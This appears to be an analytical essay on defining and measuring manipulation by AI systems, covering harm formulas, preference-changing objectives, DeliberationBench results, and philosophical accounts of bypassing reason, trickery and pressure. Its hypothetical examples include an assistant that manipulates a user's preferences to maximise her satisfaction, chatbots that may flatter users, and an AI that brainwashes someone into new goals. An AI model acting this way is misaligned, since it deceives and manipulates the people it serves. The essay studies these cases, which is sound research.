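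To capture this, Richens and colleagues formalise a standard philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Write $a$ for the action, $x$ for the circumstances, $y$ for the outcome and $U$ for how good the result is for the person. Let $\bar{a}$ be some default action and $y^*$ an outcome it might have had. The harm is

$$h(a, x, y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

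Expected harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, found by comparing what actually happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. Cases in which she would have been no better off count as zero, so benefits to some patients can't cancel harm to others. If survival is valued at 1 and death at 0, and the default is no treatment, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0. The second has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the chance that it kills someone who would otherwise have recovered.

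This improves on the earlier measures because it separates two actions whose outcomes have the same statistics. But it separates treatments, and the question is about ways of persuading people to accept them. Suppose a doctor honestly explains the second treatment, the only one available at his hospital, to a patient who would otherwise go untreated, and she chooses it. At another hospital, a doctor terrifies a similar patient into accepting the first treatment. Compared with saying nothing, the honest explanation has an expected harm of 0.1 and the scare has none. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting harm from utility, with a weight $\lambda$ for how strongly the designer wants to avoid harm. With $\lambda = 1$, the honest explanation scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the scare scores 0.8.

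Beneficial manipulation is also fairly common outside hypothetical cases. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss organ donation, where the default on a form strongly affects how many people register because changing it takes effort. A default that registers people unless they object may save lives without affecting donors in any way they would mind. Some people still call it manipulation, arguing that it bypasses the person's own deliberation.

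One reply is that bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm. The definition allows this, because $U$ can depend on the action as well as the outcome. If the patient minds being frightened into a decision, surviving after a scare can be worth less to her than surviving after an explanation, and the scare then does some harm even if it saves her life. This may well be true of her. But a designer who writes it into $U$ must already know which of the doctor's actions were scares, which is what the designer was supposed to learn from the measure of harm.

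Choosing a default action raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging negligence. For a doctor's words, the default could be silence or an ordinary honest consultation. The consultation is the more demanding default, since it would count a scare as harmful if honest information would have led the patient to a better choice. If she would have chosen the same treatment either way, the harm is again zero. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that assigns utility to outcomes and compares it with a default level. The designer then has to choose that level instead of a default action, but how the patient came to her decision would still count only if the description of the outcome included it.

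### Whether she approves afterwards

All of this assumes that the patient's preferences stay fixed while someone measures how well they are satisfied. If influence changes her preferences, someone must decide which ones count. The simplest approach is to ask her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what they want, such as how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them later whether they approve of a change that has already happened. This has the great merit of relying on people's own judgement. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues also point out that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of the answers, and that it might be wrong to honour some of the wishes.

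Another problem with later approval is that the influence may have produced it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and it soothes her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than reminders to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely content. She approves of the change, though she would have been horrified by it when she made her original request.

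People may also regret changing their minds when nobody did anything wrong. If the patient has the operation after an honest argument and suffers a rare complication, she may wish she had never agreed to it, but her regret is poor evidence of how the doctor persuaded her.

The same paper tries to find an objective that would handle such cases. In its models, an AI system's actions change both the world and the person's preferences, and each set of preferences she might come to have can judge the whole course of events. The designer has to say whose judgement to maximise. There are eight candidates:

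| Objective | Whose preferences decide | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has at each moment | Pays for giving her preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Initial reward | The ones she started with | Can lock her into them after she has good reason to change |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
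| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter their course | Often rules out doing anything useful |
| Myopic reward | The ones she has now, with no planning ahead | Still permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All the ones she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

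The last, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no system, according to every set of preferences she might reach. Among such systems, it picks one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without making it worse for another. It would allow changes that she would not object to at any stage, but there may not be many of those.

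A system that serves the preferences a person starts with can still change those preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and so makes him want to stop.

The most telling case is a pair of stories with the same ratings and the same rules for how the system's actions change what each person wants. In the first, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates it −100, against 10 for being left alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at 100. In the second, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudge, but after it she has energy and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is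 tired and objects.

An objective that uses final preferences favours influencing both of them after a single step, because the influenced Bob and the energised Diana both rate it at 100. Real-time reward favours influence only over more steps. Over three steps, influencing either of them scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving them alone scores 30. An objective that uses initial preferences favours leaving both alone. Many people would like the system to encourage Diana and spare Bob, but no rule that depends only on these numbers can do that.

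The example is open to dispute, because Diana may have a right to her sofa, in which case the two verdicts agree. The paper also concedes that a fuller description might separate the cases by recording what people object to in Bob's conversion, but it doubts that designers could gather all such information from people in practice, particularly in the form of rewards. If people object to how Bob came by his new opinions, the missing information is about the process. Franklin and colleagues allow for this by separating people's wishes about which preferences to have from their wishes about how preferences should form. It is better to ask Bob whether he accepts the *method*, after telling him what it was, than to ask whether he likes the result, but that question no longer tests the outcome.

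### A standard borrowed from deliberation

If individual approval is too easy to manufacture, a group of people who have thought carefully might supply the standard instead. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from *deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups, let them question experts who disagree with one another, and then poll them again. The difference between the two polls is an estimate of how the public would change its mind if it had the time and help to think.

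The benchmark uses four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They covered 65 policy proposals on subjects including taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of the same proposals and then assigned each person to one of six language models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed the proposals with their model, and the rest, the control group, talked to theirs about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

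The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who had them said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual views shifted by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), so associations this strong would be unlikely if there were no relationship. The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so chatting with a model does not seem to explain the result on its own. The six models differed little in how they moved opinion, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

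Conversations with the models did not reduce polarisation as deliberation had in the polls. Deliberation reduced the spread of people's opinions (the standard deviation) by 0.13, but after the conversations the spread grew by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 in the polls and grew by only 0.03 after the conversations. The increase in spread is only modest evidence against the models, because it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views would not do.

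Average shifts can agree even when the spread of opinion changes in opposite directions. Take four people who rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If deliberation brings them to 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average rises from 5 to 5.5 and their ratings move closer together. If a flattering chatbot leaves them at 2, 4, 7 and 9, the average also rises to 5.5, but their ratings move further apart. A correlation between average shifts is also a fairly loose comparison because it would be the same if the models had moved everyone twice as far.

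Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion ought to move, as long as they agree that deliberative polling is a fair way to move it. That is an advantage over the truth test on questions with no agreed answer, and over a random recommender, which few people would choose as a guide to their political views. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark still involves some value judgements, because experts decide what goes into the briefing materials.

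But only the standard is based on procedure. The polls are trusted because of how participants changed their minds, while the models are graded on where users' opinions ended up. Grading an exam against an honestly worked-out answer key likewise doesn't show whether a student worked out the answers or copied them. A model could pass by inventing statistics that moved opinion in the same direction as the polls, or fail by telling users about an important study, published after a poll, that moved them the other way. Hewitt and colleagues recognize the second problem and say that it would be wrong to penalize a model for such a divergence.

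They also state that similar shifts in opinion do not show that the same mechanism caused them, and they advise against using the benchmark as a training target. It is reasonable to use it for monitoring, since a model with a strong partisan slant would probably push opinion away from the polls on at least some topics. They recommend investigating how a model and a poll each changed people's minds when the two move opinion in opposite directions. An investigator would need to do the same when the two agree before concluding that the model had persuaded anyone honestly.

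## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reason

Investigators studying how a model changed someone's mind need some idea of what to look for. Philosophers most often point to *bypassing reason*, which means influencing someone without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons, or by distorting it. Gorin writes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) that if there is a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulators intentionally bypass reason.

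The idea that manipulation bypasses reason suits AI systems fairly well. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which nobody can identify in many cases where an algorithm picks what people see. Bypassing happens in the hearer, so researchers could look for it without first deciding what, if anything, the system intended. But philosophers use "bypassing" to mean several different things, and each meaning misclassifies some ordinary cases.

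### How much of the reasoning has to go missing

Literally bypassing someone's reason means producing a belief or action without any input from deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement in which the words "Drink Coke" flash past too quickly for anyone to notice, and viewers then buy Coke without thinking about it. Subliminal messages probably don't work like that, but if they did, most people would call them manipulation. Philosophers have invented more dramatic cases, such as one Gorin cites, in which a dean who wants a colleague to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into adopting new values.

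This reading makes manipulation very rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of the ten everyday tactics it lists bypasses deliberation completely. The scare doesn't either, since the patient pictures her death, works out that the operation would make it less likely, and agrees to have it. In Gorin's example, a sceptical politician quotes Scripture to win over religious voters, and the trick works only if they infer from the quotations that he is like them. Chatbots also work through language, which a person has to understand and think about at least a little, so a detector for influence with no deliberation at all would detect almost nothing.

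Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses only *conscious* reasoning, because the person doesn't notice it. According to the encyclopedia, the political theorist Alan Ware gave an early version of this view in 1981, when he described manipulation as influence that its target doesn't know about or doesn't understand. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave an especially influential version in 2019, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement). It also explains what is wrong with them, since people can't examine an influence they haven't noticed.

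But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss. One repair is to say that the manipulator hides the intention, but not necessarily the influence. That doesn't help with a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants.

There are also hidden influences that may not be manipulation. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, adapts an example from Joel Rudinow in which a man at a fork in the road gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. When drivers ask him the way to Pinsk, he sends them to Minsk. Todd thinks this isn't manipulation, perhaps because the lie relies on people's general habit of trusting directions and not on special knowledge of the drivers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would disagree, because they count all deception as manipulation. If Todd is right, though, a system that draws on years of a user's clicks is a better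 candidate for manipulation than the man at the fork.

A cleaner counterexample is a teacher who plants a mistake in a proof, hoping that her students will find it. Her influence works only while they don't know about the plan, but few students would complain.

A designer could not reliably detect manipulation by explaining an influence to some people and seeing whether it still works on them. The test would apply the philosopher Alan Strudler's suggestion that a chain of events is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour only because she is unaware of the chain. But it would wrongly count the teacher's planted mistake as manipulation, because explaining the mistake would ruin the exercise. It might also miss a guilt trip, because people often give in to guilt trips that they recognise.

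The broadest reading comes from Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this reading, an influence can go through conscious deliberation and still bypass *rational* deliberation by adding something non-rational to it. The scare and the guilt trip now count as manipulation, but so do many harmless things. Graphic warnings about smoking would count, as would many appeals to the Golden Rule, because asking someone to imagine being treated the same way often works through feelings more than facts. Even dressing up for an interview would count, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is usually like.

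Todd's version of the last example is wearing cologne on a date. He suggests that it doesn't seem manipulative because people who agree to go on dates know, or should know, that such tactics are within the rules. That sounds right. Since the rules of dating are a social convention, measuring only how the cologne affected someone's thinking would miss what makes it acceptable.

### Feelings that might be reasons

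An obvious way to fix this definition is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Smoking is dangerous, so a smoker who sees a warning photograph of a diseased lung and feels nothing may have understood less than one who feels afraid. If fear can be part of reasoning, the warning engages reason and isn't manipulation.

By the same argument, the doctor's scare may not bypass reason either, since the doctor also uses a vivid picture to produce fear of a real danger. To separate the two cases, we have to judge that the smoker's fear is reasonable and the patient's isn't, which the idea of bypassing was supposed to tell us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same circle. If no emotional appeal is rational, then appealing to the Golden Rule is manipulative. If some are, we still have to work out which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the original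 question. An earlier version of its entry on manipulation suggests that we may need an independent definition of manipulation before we can tell in what sense it bypasses reason.

Several philosophers have kept the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason but dropped the claim that it bypasses reason. Jason Hanna describes at least some manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators rely on the target's rational faculties and exploit them, so that she responds badly to her reasons. She may do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. For example, a doctor who frightens patients into an operation, but only those whom it suits, leaves each of them with the right choice, so he passes tests of the outcome. Renzo can still object that the patients chose the operation out of misplaced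 terror.

It is less clear which reasons are "her reasons". Suppose the patient wrongly believes that anaesthetics usually kill people. She thinks she has an excellent reason to refuse the operation, but in fact she has none. A doctor who frightens her into accepting it makes her less responsive to the reasons she thinks she has and more responsive to the reasons she actually has. The encyclopedia lists several more kinds of reason, including moral and prudential ones. According to its entry, these accounts are hard to assess until someone specifies which kind matters.

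### James and Jacques

Gorin gives an example that threatens all of these readings. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself, as James intended.

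James needs Jacques to reason well, and Jacques does. James doesn't stir up a panic, exploit a bias or stop Jacques from thinking calmly. If this is manipulation, as Gorin believes, a person can manipulate someone using only good arguments, without bypassing or damaging their reason.

Suppose a philosophy tutor who has no interest in the money, and no idea what Jacques thinks about life without God, gives him the same arguments in the same words. Jacques reasons in the same way and reaches the same conclusion. Hardly anyone would accuse the tutor of manipulation, but the tutor and James differ only in what they know and want. A score that depends only on the message and on what happens in Jacques's mind must therefore be the same for both.

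A defender of the bypassing account can reply that the example takes too narrow a view of reason, whose purpose is to lead people to do what there is good reason to do, and not only to help them act on what they already believe. If Jacques was wrong to think a godless life worthless, then James exploited that mistake and kept Jacques's reason from serving that purpose.

Gorin answers with two cases in which the listeners act on good reasons. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular. She argues for them persuasively, wins, and pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that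 the popular policies were also correct.

The two-month plot seems the better example. Anyone who later read the plotter's diary would feel manipulated, though perhaps only into trusting him, not into accepting arguments that were sound whoever made them. A defender could then say that people trusted him because they had a false picture of his motives, which is a familiar way of being misled. The candidate's case is a less convincing example, because people who dislike what she did may object only to how little she said about her main aim.

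Another reply is that James must have left something out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* examines a persuader who gives sound arguments for a conclusion but suppresses information the listener would find relevant. James presumably doesn't dwell on the many atheists who find their lives worth living. If that omission matters, Jacques reasoned well from a biased selection, and someone could in principle detect the bias by comparing what James said with what he himself knew. But the story doesn't depend on the omission, because James could also present the case for a meaningful life without God, confident that Jacques would reject it.

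A defender of the definition can deny that James manipulates anyone. People can do terrible things by honest means, such as giving a murderer his victim's correct address, and perhaps James is a wicked man who persuades rationally. This reply saves the definition but makes it less useful to a designer, who presumably wants to prevent AI systems from behaving like James whether or not that behavior counts as manipulation.

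Gorin argues that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they use good reasons whenever those work better. A system rewarded for changing beliefs, like Wei and colleagues' simulated prosecutors, is in a similar position.

### Wordings, defaults and cafeteria shelves

Nudges are much milder than anything James does, and they are the most disputed cases of bypassing reason. Gorin describes a ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, who wants every treatment that might improve her health or extend her life. Her doctor thinks one expensive treatment would be wasted on her, since she probably has no more than six months to live, and he has already decided not to provide it. To avoid hurting her by saying so, he tells her that 10% of patients who receive the treatment die, rather than that 90% survive. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it.

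The doctor has used a weakness Ms. Jackson already had, rather than putting her into a panic, and she has chosen against her own priorities. But a doctor can also use the same weakness to serve a patient's priorities. In Gorin's other example, a severely depressed patient struggles to make the decision that fits her own considered judgement, and her doctor makes it easier by the way he words the figures. The wording stands in for reasoning that her illness has impaired. Gorin still calls this manipulation, though he doesn't think it is wrong.

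Defenders of nudging reply that the doctor has to choose some wording. The usual answer is that a subway passenger may not deliberately push his rival out of the door, even though some jostling is unavoidable. But this answer causes trouble for the bypassing account. Suppose a coin toss had led Ms. Jackson's doctor to give the mortality figure. She would have heard the same sentence and reasoned in the same way. If only the deliberate choice is manipulative, then nothing in her reasoning makes it manipulative.

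The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* he argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. When an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they object, an employee who stays in could be sensibly treating the default as a recommendation from someone who has looked into pensions, rather than being lazy. Likewise, taking the dish at eye level may be a decent way to choose lunch if the cafeteria manager cares about food, but it is a worse way to choose cereal in a supermarket where manufacturers pay for the best shelves.

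A nudge can give someone a reason and still mislead them. The wording Ms. Jackson hears expresses her doctor's opinion that she shouldn't have the treatment. But she takes it as a sign that the treatment is dangerous, when his actual reasons are that she doesn't have long to live and that someone else needs the resources.

Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describes how nudging works in more neutral terms. People are disposed to decide by particular heuristics, or rules of thumb, and a nudge is a feature of the environment that enables such a disposition. If this is right, it seems unlikely that all nudges bypass reason or that none do. Whether a nudge bypasses reason will depend on whether the rule of thumb was a good one to use in that situation.

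Some nudges even help people take in evidence. Levy calls these *nudges to reason* in *Nudges in a post-truth world*. Someone who would dismiss a finding on a news channel she distrusts might accept it on one she likes, so an official releases it through that one. The evidence has the same weight either way, and she becomes more responsive to it. Critics can object that the choice of channel works on something other than her judgement of the evidence. Geoff Keeling argued that Levy had failed to show that such nudges respect people's autonomy. Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that the objection shows at most that they *may* threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. That seems fair, but a measure would have to detect those circumstances. Checking whether people end up with true beliefs wouldn't be enough, because, as Grundmann points out in *The Possibility of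 Epistemic Nudging*, people who don't respond to evidence can also be nudged into true beliefs by triggering automatic mechanisms and sometimes even biases.

### The same facts in different words

Part of this debate does lend itself to measurement. Give people the same facts in different words and see whether they choose differently. If $m$ and $m'$ are two messages that state the same facts, the score is

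$$R = \left|\,P(\text{yes} \mid m) - P(\text{yes} \mid m')\,\right|$$

where each term is the probability that someone agrees to the operation after hearing that message. In the lung-cancer study by McNeil, Pauker and Sox, 75% chose surgery with the survival wording and 58% with the mortality wording, so $R$ is 0.17. The test also works for defaults and food placement. A designer can reverse the default, or swap the fruit and the cake, while leaving people the same options.

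This redescription test works better for groups than for individuals. Hearing "90% survive" affects how a person then responds to "10% die", so the natural design gives the two wordings to different people. The results show the wording's net effect on the group, but not whose choices it changed. If the survival wording never put anyone off surgery, it changed the choice of 17% of people. But the two percentages would be the same if 42% of people chose surgery only with the survival wording and 25% chose it only with the mortality wording, and the wording would then have determined the choice of two thirds of people. A designer can avoid this problem by trying both wordings on a simulated user and resetting her in between, though this tests the simulation and not a person.

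A large gap doesn't show which wording distorted people's judgement, or whether either did. Perhaps 75% of people would choose surgery after thinking clearly and the mortality wording frightens some of them off, or perhaps only 58% would and the survival wording makes some others too hopeful. For the same reason, the test can't distinguish Ms. Jackson's doctor from the doctor with the depressed patient. They get the same score if their wordings had equally strong effects.

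The test also can't distinguish a bias from a sensible inference, since patients may treat the doctor's choice of words as advice. Choosing the wording by coin toss, and telling patients so, would help. If the gap then disappears, patients had been reading an opinion into the words. If it remains, something else about the words is influencing them, unless they didn't believe the coin toss decided the wording.

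Good explanations can get a high score too. Macchi and Zulato's clearer table of deaths removed a framing effect without changing the facts. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a theorem adds nothing to the axioms that logically imply it. If "the same facts" means logically equivalent facts, a proof that changes a student's mind gets a high score whenever she already accepted the axioms. A designer who wants to exempt proofs has to say which implications people should have seen for themselves, which requires a view of what good reasoning is.

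Many kinds of manipulation get a low score. A doctor who invents a survival rate may be equally persuasive however he phrases it. A guilt trip can work in many wordings, and James's arguments would presumably still work in any faithful paraphrase.

### Learning to love jazz

Beliefs can be checked against evidence, but nobody can prove to you that you should love jazz. People's values still change, and some ways of changing them seem worse than others. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that values are malleable, as the first step of a longer argument. The core claim of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. A penalty for moving people away from their starting preferences ignores the requirement not to prevent legitimate change.

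"Legitimate" here describes how a change comes about, not whether the new values are good, just as a legitimate election can produce a bad government. Ammann illustrates the distinction with people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a long series of jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is going to concerts and reading books about it. Most people would accept what happened to Daniel and object to what happened to Elsa, although both end up with the same taste. Ammann finds Finley's case unclear, which seems right.

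Daniel's taste changes mostly because he hears the music, not because he weighs up evidence for jazz. On Ammann's account, his case is different because he directs the process himself and could slow it, stop it or change its course whenever he liked. This is a big change to the bypassing account, because the test becomes who was in charge rather than whether reasons produced the change. A designer could check, for example, whether jazz videos stop coming after Finley marks a few as unwanted, and whether the next session starts with jazz again after a week away.

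A system could pass such checks and still be objectionable. A cult can let its members leave freely if it removes their wish to leave. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on whether manipulation has a usable formal definition, describes an AI system that brainwashes someone into deeply wanting to maximise paperclips. The victim then carries out a clever plan to do so. Because the victim still plans well, a test of how well they reason afterwards would show nothing wrong.

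Failing the checks doesn't prove that a change was illegitimate either. People sometimes give up the power to stop for good reasons, as when someone with an addiction enters a clinic after agreeing that the staff won't let her leave for a week. Someone who takes an antidepressant may want different things a month later, although nobody gave her any reason to want them. Few people would call that illegitimate if she asked for the prescription and knew what the drug did. Consent in advance seems to matter in both cases, and a record of what happened afterwards won't include it. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and accepts that it doesn't cover everything.

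### Which mental processes count as reasoning

To measure bypassing, a designer needs a model of the mental processes through which a message can affect a person, and must decide which of them count as reasoning. The score is the part of the change produced by the processes that don't count. Suppose the scare moved the patient from 0.30 to 0.80, with dread producing 0.40 of the change and the doctor's figures producing 0.10. The score is 0.40 if dread isn't reasoning, but it could be zero if fear of death is a proper part of thinking about an operation. More data about the patient wouldn't settle which is right.

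The psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking is a poor test of whether influence bypasses reason. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* sets out the common assumption that people make choices on two levels, one fast and automatic, the other slow and reflective, and that nudges take advantage of the fast one. If only the slow level counted as reasoning, most of ordinary life would bypass reason, because deliberating takes too long for most everyday choices. The test would also misjudge particular cases. An experienced nurse who sees at a glance that a patient is getting worse is responding to evidence, and someone else can spend a whole evening inventing excuses for a decision she has already made.

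Gorin defines rational capacities by what they allow people to do, such as revising their beliefs logically, judging their options against their values, adjusting to new information and acting on their conclusions. This is more sensible than defining them by speed. But the definition describes what reasoning achieves, so the designer still has to work out which mental processes achieve it.

It is tempting to let a machine learn this from people's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why behaviour is not enough. AI researchers often assume that a person picks an option $c$ with a probability that follows

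$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how much she can expect to value the option, and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks what she values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always taking the option she values most. If we flip the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$, their product stays the same, so the formula predicts the same choices, but it now describes someone who reliably picks whatever she values least. Nobody believes this about people in general, but no record of their choices can rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler models doesn't rule it out either.

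The patient's case is a less absurd version of the same problem. She agreed to the operation after the scare, perhaps because she cares mainly about living longer and the fear distorted her judgement, or perhaps because she cares a great deal about not living in dread and chose sensibly. Both explanations fit what she did, so the designer has to make assumptions about the kinds of mistake people make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make good use of limited time and mental effort, so some apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts. A measure built on such a model would probably count less influence as bypassing reason than one that treated every departure from perfect rationality as a fault.

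*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that there may be no useful line between persuasion and manipulation. People ordinarily think they have been manipulated when their action traces back to someone else's free will rather than their own. But every decision has earlier causes in biology and circumstance, and the better an AI system can model a person, the less sense it makes to single out some of that person's decisions as truly their own. The essay adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. It also discusses a 2024 proposal by Max Harms, who knew of no formal way to separate the two and suggested penalising both as a stopgap. He admitted that this would discourage a system from even talking about the history of philosophy.

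The point about causes seems hasty. Every step a pocket calculator takes has a physical cause, and we can still tell a working calculator from one with a stuck key. Similarly, a patient who would have changed her mind if the survival figures had been worse differs from one who would not, even if someone could predict both. However, while everyone agrees on what a calculator should display for 7 × 8, there is no such agreement about how frightened a patient with a 10% chance of dying should be.

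## Manipulation defined by the influencer's aim: trickery, pressure, carelessness and intent

The doctor who frightens his patient tries to make her more afraid than he thinks her disease warrants. We can see something wrong with this without knowing how much fear is right. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do, or by what he doesn't care about, rather than by what happens in the other person's head. Such a definition can distinguish between two people who give the same message with the same result.

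### Three levers

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a person's mind to a machine with three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only when it matters to her situation. A desire should fit her own view of what she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the facts and draw her attention to what is important. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Philosophers call this the *trickery* account.

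Manipulation includes more than lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, because she gives in more easily when she is anxious. The reminder is accurate and her anxiety may be reasonable, but her job has nothing to do with which family they should visit.

Claudia Mills had proposed something similar, that manipulators try to persuade people with reasons the manipulators themselves consider bad. Noggle objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. According to a well-known story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students gave him no reason to move, but paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

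The ideal settings could depend on what is really true and appropriate, what the target thinks is, or what the influencer thinks is. Noggle chooses the influencer's view, partly because lying works the same way. A man who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. This choice also lets people tell whether they are manipulating someone, which they need to know to avoid it. The same act can then be manipulation or not, depending on the influencer's aim. A friend who describes starving children vividly so that you give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves isn't manipulating you, but a fundraiser who thinks you are already as sad as you should be and gives the same description to make you sadder is manipulating you.

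A drawback of Noggle's account is that sincere people can't manipulate. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up fears he shares is not a manipulator, and adds that he may be doing something worse. The implication is harder to accept in the case of a guilt trip described by Anne Barnhill. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) discusses the case. Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike thinks it is appropriate for her to feel extremely guilty. He is trying to make her feel as guilty as he thinks she should, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her, though most people would say he is.

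Judging Mike by an objective standard would fix this case, but it would require a theory of how much guilt a daughter should feel. Barnhill adds the condition, summarised in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), that the faulty mental state must typically be against the target's interests. Depending on how one reads "typically", this might excuse a doctor who frightens only the patients whom the operation suits.

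To apply Noggle's account, an investigator has to know how afraid the influencer thinks the target should be, how afraid he thinks she is, and how he expects his words to change that. Noggle thought this so difficult between strangers that he recommended relying on guilt rather than blame to discourage manipulation. A chatbot is easier to question. An investigator can ask it, in a separate conversation, how worried a patient with a 10% risk of death ought to be, and then check whether it tries to make patients more worried than that. But its answers are evidence only if they reflect whatever produces its messages to patients, and Kenton and colleagues warn against simply trusting what a system says about its own aims.

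### The price of saying no

The view that manipulation is trickery has trouble explaining charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his lunch, and Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. Noggle's trickery account can explain some pressure, such as sulking to make a friend give your wishes more weight than they deserve. But if Mark means what he says, his wife is right to be alarmed and to take the threat seriously, so he has not led her into a mistake. A sincere compliment that softens someone up may not lead them into one either.

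On the *pressure* account, a manipulator penalizes the target for not doing what he wants. Suppose the patient values going untreated at 5 and having the operation at 4. Her brother says he will stop speaking to her if she refuses, which lowers the value of refusing to 3, so she agrees to the operation. As with coercion, her belief that the operation is right for her may stay at 0.30. She has also reasoned well, so a test for damaged reasoning would find nothing either. But an investigator who compared her options before and after the conversation would see that her brother had made refusing worse by 2.

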